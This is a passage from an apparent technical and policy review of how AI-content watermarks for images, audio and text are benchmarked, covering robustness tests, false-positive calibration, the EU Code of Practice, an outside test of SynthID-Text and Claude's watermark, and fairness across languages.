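Regeneration did the most damage in WARP, especially to watermarks added after the image was generated. Abud and colleagues conclude that only watermarks built in during generation reliably survive regeneration. This describes two of the six watermarks, Gaussian Shading and MaXsive, better than it describes the whole class. Stable Signature is also built in, but WAVES found it almost undetectable after regeneration.

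WARP also tests adding a second watermark on top of the first. For most methods, applying the same method again effectively erased the original message. Watermarks made with a secret key could survive if the second user had a different key, and most built-in watermarks were practically unaffected.

Detection rates also depend on image size. For 24 multi-bit watermarks, the average TPR rose from 59% on images of 299 by 299 pixels to 73% on images of about 2,040 by 1,300. Most of these methods shrink a large picture before decoding it, which smooths out some of the changes made by the attack. The order of the methods barely changed, so rankings carry over between image sizes better than the rates do.

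Lee and Cho (2026), in *Latent Watermarks Under Generative Editing*, studied AI editing in more detail. They tested eight watermarks that, like Tree-Ring, hide the signal in a generator's noise, and edited the marked pictures with five editors at four strengths. For each combination, they used 100 source captions and five types of edit, such as replacing an object or changing the style. They measured detection at a nominal FPR of 1%, first straight after the edit and again after a further distortion such as compression or blur.

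At the main settings, 63% to 80% of Tree-Ring's watermarks survived the edit, depending on the editor, compared with at least 98.6% for every other method. Averaged over seven of the further distortions, detection was 36% to 47% for Tree-Ring, 80% to 93% for PRC, and above 99% for the best four methods. Tree-Ring is therefore still weak, as it was in WAVES, but not all watermarks in the starting noise share that weakness. Lee and Cho designed two of the eight methods, including one of the best four. They did not test watermarks trained to survive editing, such as Robust-Wide and VINE.

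A detection rate of 100% can also hide a weakening signal. Lee and Cho therefore report d′, the gap between the average detection scores of watermarked and unwatermarked images, divided by their typical spread:

d′ = (μ₁ − μ₀) / √((σ₁² + σ₀²) / 2)

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the watermarked scores, and μ₀ and σ₀ those of the unwatermarked ones. After five edits in a row, the detection rate for Tree-Ring had fallen from 98% to 6%. Five other methods still had a rate of 100%, but d′ had declined for four of them, so further edits might eventually push their scores below the threshold.

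### Measured and assumed false alarms

Researchers disagree about how to set the threshold behind these detection rates. An and colleagues measure the FPR by running the detector on unwatermarked images. They describe these as real images, although only the MS-COCO collection consists of photographs and the other two are AI-generated. Many papers on multi-bit watermarks calculate the FPR instead. They assume that when a decoder reads an unwatermarked picture, the bits it produces behave like fair coin flips. The chance that at least m of n bits match a given message is then

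FPR = Σ C(n, i) / 2ⁿ, summed from i = m to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i bits out of n. For a 256-bit message, requiring 167 matches gives an FPR below one in a million. A 16-bit message can never reach that level, since even a perfect match happens by chance once in 65,536 tries.

Measuring the FPR directly requires no assumption about the bits, but it takes a very large number of images. At an FPR of 0.1%, a collection of 5,000 images allows five false alarms, so the five or so highest-scoring images determine the threshold. Even if the images are a random sample, the true FPR could easily be from about 0.03% to 0.2%. Abud and colleagues estimate that measuring a rate of one in a million would take at least ten million images.

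Lee and Cho's results show that thresholds set on a small sample can miss their target FPR. They set most of their thresholds for an FPR of 1% using 100 unwatermarked images. On 500 new images, the actual rate ranged from 0.8% to 3.4%, depending on the method. Resetting the thresholds with all 600 images changed the combined detection rates by at most about four percentage points and preserved every clear difference between methods at the main settings.

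The calculation can be done for any FPR, but it may be wrong for real pictures. A clear sky or a repeated texture may affect a decoder consistently, so that some bits are usually 1 or tend to agree with each other. Abud and colleagues checked this for one 100-bit watermark, TrustMark, using 100,000 unwatermarked photographs. A statistical test confirmed that the bits were not perfect coin flips, yet the measured and calculated detection rates differed only slightly at FPRs of 1% and below. This is good evidence that the calculation works for TrustMark on ordinary photographs at FPRs down to 0.01%, where ten false alarms would be expected in a sample of this size. The sample is too small to confirm a rate of one in a million, and the result doesn't show that the same assumption holds for other decoders.

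The detector's decision rule can matter more than either problem. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, tested four versions of TrustMark on 85 unwatermarked images, each in its original form and after three mild edits. TrustMark's own detector reported a watermark at least once for between 5.9% and 15.3% of the images, depending on the version. It corrects errors in the decoded bits and reports a watermark if the result is a valid message, but random bits are often close enough to some valid message to be corrected into it. When they instead required 74 of the 100 bits to match one expected message, they found no false alarms. With only 85 images, that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 4.2%.

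A low false-match rate against one expected message also doesn't guarantee a low rate for a service that compares each picture with many messages. At a calculated rate of 6 false matches per 10 million comparisons, checking a picture against a million users' messages would produce about 0.6 false matches on average.

### Routine processing and determined attackers

Social media platforms often strip the record of origin attached to a file, and a watermark can help someone find that record again. Kazempourradi and colleagues designed their tests for this use. They tested 12 watermarking methods, many at several strengths, on 85 images, 46 audio clips and six video clips. They applied 32 changes that files commonly undergo, such as compression, resizing, cropping and resampling. To qualify for the ranking, a watermark needed an open licence, acceptable evidence on false alarms, and a bit accuracy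 of at least 95% after a common compression setting, both overall and on the worst group of files.

PixelSeal gave the best balance of quality, robustness, speed and cost for images and video, and AudioSeal did for audio. Most image watermarks handled compression and resizing well, but their results under cropping varied widely. When only the central quarter of the picture remained, the decoders for TrustMark and Video Seal did no better than chance, while WAM still recovered 96% of the bits. Increasing a watermark's strength did not always make it more robust. Video Seal's bit accuracy after compression was 100% at a medium strength but 95% at a much higher one, perhaps because the detector had not been trained on so strong a signal.

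Whether some methods passed depended on the measure used. InvisMark, which did well in WARP, had a bit accuracy of 92% after JPEG compression, below the required 95%. All its compressed images still passed the test against the expected message, but none yielded the complete message without error. InvisMark would therefore work for confirming a known message, but reading an unknown one would require error correction in the message.

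For audio, one version of AudioSeal did no better than chance after conversion to telephone quality and back, while another kept 99.9% of its bits. These tests did not include deliberate attempts to remove the watermark. DeepMark, a separate audio benchmark, covers both deliberate attacks and ordinary editing.

Tests of ordinary edits and tests of deliberate removal are both legitimate because they suit different uses. A photographer who wants credit to survive an upload needs to know whether the watermark withstands compression and cropping, since most people who repost the picture will not try to remove it. An investigator tracing a deliberate forgery has to expect removal attempts. A good result on one kind of test implies little about the other. In WAVES, Stable Signature's average detection rate was 99.5% after cropping and 0.1% after a single regeneration.

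For the same reason, scores from the two kinds of test cannot be compared. PixelSeal's 98.8% in the routine tests is the share of bits recovered after one common compression setting. A WARP score is usually the share of images still detected, at a calculated FPR of 0.01%, averaged over 34 attacks that include complete regeneration. If a watermark scores 99% on the first measure and 70% on the second, the 29-point difference is not a loss of robustness, and the watermark may still be more robust than a rival that has published only the first score.

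## Has a shared evaluation standard emerged?

European regulators have decided which properties of a watermark a provider must test, but not how to run the tests or what result is good enough. Article 50 of the AI Act requires marking that is effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), written by independent experts chaired by Kalina Bontcheva and Anja Bechmann, explains how providers can meet this duty. Signing is voluntary, and about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission. Signatories can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, while other providers have to show that their own measures are adequate.

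The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable shortly before the duty began. Systems launched on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply from the start, but providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December.

### What the Code requires

| Property | What providers must achieve | How they show it |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness (Measure 3.1) | People can get a detection result and understand it | An assessment with users, with no numerical metric |
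| Reliability (3.2) | The detector tells the provider's unaltered content from other content | Error rates on varied samples of both |
| Robustness (3.3) | Detection survives ordinary edits, and the provider has assessed deliberate attacks | The same metrics as for reliability |
| Interoperability (3.4) | People can check content without having to know which provider's detector to use | A shared access method, a public signpost in the content, a joint detector or something comparable, by 2 February 2027 |

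"Reliability" here is close to what watermarking researchers call detectability. The Code has no equivalent of quality. It requires watermarks to be imperceptible, but none of the four measures calls for providers to test whether the watermark makes an answer less accurate or a program less likely to work.

Measure 3.3 lists ordinary edits. Some leave the content in place, such as compression, added noise, screenshots, replaced words, and letters swapped for lookalikes. Others shift its position, such as cropping, rotation, changes of pitch or speed, paraphrasing, and translation into another language and back. Providers also have to consider printing and scanning a page, re-recording a sound, and filming a screen. The Code names copying, removal, regeneration and modification of the mark as deliberate attacks, but each provider decides which of them are plausible threats to its product.

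Most of these edits also appear in academic benchmarks, but the Code does not say how strong each edit should be. A provider can report that it tested rotation whether it rotated its test images by 2° or by 30°, which was enough to defeat many watermarks in WARP.

The Code also sets no false positive rate and no minimum detection rate, so a provider could report a much higher detection rate for the same watermark by allowing more false positives. The glossary relates "error rate" to the chance of wrongly classifying content as AI-generated. On a literal reading, a detector that never flags anything would have a perfect score. Measure 3.2 presumably rules this out because it also requires tests on marked content, but it doesn't require providers to report false positives and missed detections separately.

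The list of ordinary edits includes paraphrasing, which is odd because paraphrasing removes so many text watermarks. A provider whose watermark fails after paraphrasing can still comply if nothing better is technically feasible, but the Code doesn't specify how to determine this. Plain text depends on the watermark alone because, unlike images and files, it can't carry signed metadata as a second mark.

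Under Measure 4.2, signatories test their systems against internal benchmarks and industry best practice until recognised benchmarks emerge, in particular ones that the Commission's AI Office has endorsed. Regulators can review the results. The Code encourages signatories to help create public benchmarks and reference datasets, partly through a taskforce that the Commission says has yet to be set up.

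Under the 2026 regulation, the Commission can impose common rules only if it finds the Code inadequate. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate, so for now a common protocol is more likely to come from the taskforce or a standards body than from binding rules.

### An outside test of SynthID-Text

The watermark that Anthropic announced in August 2026 illustrates the questions this arrangement leaves unanswered. It is a version of SynthID-Text, the tournament method Google uses in Gemini. Some users objected that it would degrade Claude's output, especially code. Within a week, a tool advertised as removing the watermark had more than 10,000 stars on GitHub, although nobody had published evidence that the tool worked.

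Users cannot turn Claude's watermark off, so Nemecek and colleagues could not compare Claude with and without it. Instead, they tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two open models, using the setting that preserves a model's probabilities on average. For each of 500 open-ended prompts, each model wrote a watermarked answer, an unwatermarked answer from the same random seed, and a second unwatermarked answer from a different seed. The third answer is a control that shows how much answers vary when only the seed changes. The researchers did the same for 364 programming problems, with ten samples per problem.

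The tolerances for changes in quality were fixed in advance. Perplexity could change by up to 5%, an LLM judge could prefer the watermarked answer between 45% and 55% of the time, and the share of programs that passed their tests could change by up to five percentage points.

| | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity change from the watermark | −0.3% | −0.3% |
| Perplexity change from a new seed alone | 0.0% | +1.5% |
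| Judge's preference for watermarked prose | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Programs passing, watermarked | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Programs passing, unwatermarked | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Prose detected at 200 tokens, 1% FPR | 39% | 39% |
| Prose detected at 400 tokens, 1% FPR | 59% | 56% |
| AUROC for prose, full length | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| AUROC for code, full length | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The watermark had no measurable effect on the quality of prose. On code, it made no clear difference to Gemma's score but lowered Llama's score by 3.1 points. Nemecek and colleagues describe the loss as at most three points, which slightly understates it. The confidence interval for Llama extends just past their five-point tolerance, so the true loss could be larger than the measured one.

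Any loss of quality is surprising at a setting that preserves the model's probabilities. But they are preserved only on average over keys, so one bad key could make several of the ten samples worse. Repeating the test with new keys, as Piet and colleagues do in MarkMyWords, would help show whether the method or the key caused the loss.

These results look much better than those of Rieff and colleagues, who found that SynthID-Text added faults to medical answers. The tests differed in subject matter, in how they looked for errors, and in watermark strength. Rieff and colleagues aimed to detect at least 99% of texts, while the setting in the newer test caught 39% at 200 tokens. A provider that discloses only the name "SynthID-Text" therefore leaves it unclear whether its watermark is nearly harmless but often missed, or easy to detect but harmful.

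The Code exempts very short text from watermarking but requires it for free-form text of more than 200 tokens. At that length, the detector in this test missed 61% of watermarked answers, even with a false positive rate of 1%. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, lowering that rate to 0.1% would cut detection from 39% to about 15%.

Doubling the length of the text raised detection from 39% to 56% or 59%, less than the roughly 72% the simple theory predicts if every answer carries an equally strong signal. This is probably because answers differ in entropy, and those with very little stay hard to detect even when long.

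Code was even harder, and the detector could hardly find the watermark in it. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark, and fewer than 1% of Gemma's programs reached 200 tokens. In this test, weak detection was a more consistent problem than the damage to code that users had worried about.

A provider may achieve better results than these figures. The detector in the test averages the token scores, but Google also distributes a trained detector, and Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* mentions a worked example of training one. Weak detection alone doesn't put a provider in breach of the Code. Its drafters expected watermarks to be less reliable in short texts, so they allow providers to restrict text detectors to verified experts.

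### Evidence about the deployed products

The test used a published method on two small models. It cannot show how Claude behaves, because outsiders do not know how strong Claude's watermark is, how Anthropic calibrates the detector, or whether the watermark switches off below some entropy cutoff. Anthropic says it doesn't apply the watermark where an exact output is required, but it has not published a threshold for this or the share of Claude's code that goes unmarked as a result.

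In the largest study of a deployed text watermark, Google served a watermarked model to some Gemini users and compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings over nearly 20 million responses. It found no statistically significant difference. This is good evidence that users did not become noticeably less satisfied, but Google published only aggregate results, and nobody outside the company could check them. Google also used the setting that preserves the model's probabilities, which should keep average quality the same anyway. User ratings can also miss errors that users don't notice, such as a wrong drug name.

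Anthropic cites this comparison to support its own watermark. It also reports that internal tests on Claude found no effect on content, creativity or readability, but it gives no figures.

Nemecek and colleagues sort the disputed claims by what it would take to settle them. Anyone can check Anthropic's assurance that the text contains no hidden characters, and the checks so far support it. Testing quality requires matched outputs from Claude with and without the watermark, which only Anthropic can produce. The assurance that the watermark cannot identify a user is harder to check because it depends on how the company assigns its keys. If each customer had a separate key, Anthropic could trace a text by finding the key that matched. Outsiders could not distinguish this from a single shared key by experiment, so an auditor would have to inspect the key management.

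Access to Claude's detector has improved since the announcement. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the detector is in private preview for regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups and some enterprises that need it for their own compliance. Most people still cannot test a text for the watermark, as Stellman (2026) noted on 20 November in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*.

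Approved researchers could now measure how well the detector works on Claude's text, before and after editing. If the detector returns a score rather than a yes or no, they could compare its performance at several thresholds instead of only one. They would also need to vary the sampling settings, because Anthropic warns that six older models may not reliably watermark their text when a user changes the temperature or similar options.

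### Languages and groups of people

Benchmark designers had largely ignored bias in watermarking robustness when ICLR invited work on the subject for its 2025 workshop. *Who Gets Flagged?* (Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed seven general benchmarks, including WaterBench, MarkMyWords, WAVES and W-Bench. Only AudioMarkBench reported results by language or population group.

AudioMarkBench tested 25 languages and grouped speakers by sex and age. After some edits, the detector accepted forged watermarks more often in women's speech than in men's. The rate of missed watermarks was also unusual for some languages, including Georgian and Esperanto, depending on the method and the edit.

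The clearest evidence for text concerns people who write in English as a second language. Studies by Xie and colleagues compared essays by native and non-native speakers who had used AI only for permitted help, such as correcting grammar. The model changed more words in the non-native speakers' essays, so those essays carried a stronger watermark and crossed the detection threshold more often.

*Who Gets Flagged?* counts human writing edited by a model as a false positive, which is misleading. The detector correctly finds a watermark, because the model chose some of the words. The error occurs when a teacher treats the watermark as proof that the student did not write the essay. Measuring the false positive rate on fully human text does not capture this error, and lowering that rate would not fix it. A benchmark would need a separate category for human writing that a model has edited, and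 published error rates for such text are scarce.

Language also affects how much watermark signal a passage with a given meaning can carry, because tokenisers, which split text into tokens, often break Chinese or Arabic into more pieces than equivalent English. Translating a watermarked text into another language can reduce detection to near chance. Translating it there and back did much less damage in MarkMyWords, perhaps because translating back restores many of the original words. A benchmark that tests only round-trip translation would therefore miss the more damaging case.

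Nemecek and colleagues also report that evaluations across 11 languages, including their 2026 audit *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking*, found differences in quality and detectability. Those evaluations used open models, and no provider has published such results for a deployed watermark.

For images, the evidence is only indirect. One study found that JPEG compression reduced the accuracy of face recognition more for people with darker skin, by up to 34%. This is a reason to test whether compression also affects watermarks unevenly, but a watermark detector may not behave like a face recognition system.

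Nemecek and colleagues want every benchmark to report false positives and missed watermarks separately for each language and group of people, at a fixed threshold, before and after editing, with sample sizes and confidence intervals. The Code comes close to this by calling for tests on content of varied "length, size, diversity, and semantics", but it doesn't mention languages or groups. Any gaps could be harder to fix than to measure. For example, a provider could set a different threshold for each group, but the detector would then need to know which group a writer belongs to.

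### Should there be one standard?

In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek and colleagues argue that disclosure will resolve little without a common protocol. Existing benchmarks use different metrics, text lengths, edits and false positive rates, so the same watermark could pass one and fail another. They ask vendors to release matched outputs, detector scores and the settings of the deployed watermark. They also want accredited audits, a shared test protocol and a common way to query every provider's detector.

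Some of the powers needed for audits already exist. Under the 2026 regulation, the AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, which would include Claude and Gemini. It can order a provider to give access to a system and can appoint independent auditors. But those auditors would still need an agreed test, and the regulation does not require the AI Office to publish everything they find.

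The 2025 workshop's policy panel, *The Role of AI Watermarking Researchers in Providing Actionable Policy Decisions* (2025), gave the main warning against uniform standards. Its members came from Adobe, Hugging Face, the voice company Resemble AI and Singapore's media regulator. According to the organisers' summary, *Highlights from the First ICLR 2025 Watermarking Workshop*, the panel concluded that policy should address specific uses, such as tracing the origin of content, and avoid "rigid, one-size-fits-all technical standards". It also concluded that some uses need public detectors and others need private ones.

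Research on benchmarks supports some of that caution. Crediting photographers and tracing forgeries call for different tests, so a single pass mark would suit one of them badly. Providers could also tune their watermarks to any fixed public test.

These objections apply more to requiring a single watermark or pass mark than to adopting a common way of measuring. A protocol could specify the strength of each edit and the false positive rates to report, then set different requirements for different uses. Testers could keep some edits secret and replace them regularly.

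Disclosure is harder to agree on, because the information that helps an auditor may also help an attacker. Nemecek and colleagues argue that publishing the watermark's strength or entropy cutoff would not make removal easier, since the attacks that work, such as paraphrasing, do not use this information. The argument is less convincing for detector scores, because an attacker who can see the score after every edit can keep the edits that lower it. This is one reason to give scores only to accredited testers. The Code accordingly tells providers to protect a detector if uncontrolled access could compromise the watermark.

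Standards bodies had not produced a shared evaluation standard by September 2026. NIST, the US standards agency, has published guidance on synthetic content that discusses how to evaluate watermarks, but Nemecek and colleagues judged that neither this guidance nor the Commission's powers had yet led to a protocol specific enough to run.

C2PA, an open industry standard that Anthropic and many others use, specifies how to attach a signed record of origin to a file so that any compatible program can read the record and check the signature. It does not provide a way to measure how often a watermark detector is right, and the record is lost if someone takes a screenshot or strips the metadata. After editing, a file's signed record and its watermark can contradict each other, and neither C2PA nor the Code specifies which one a reader should believe.
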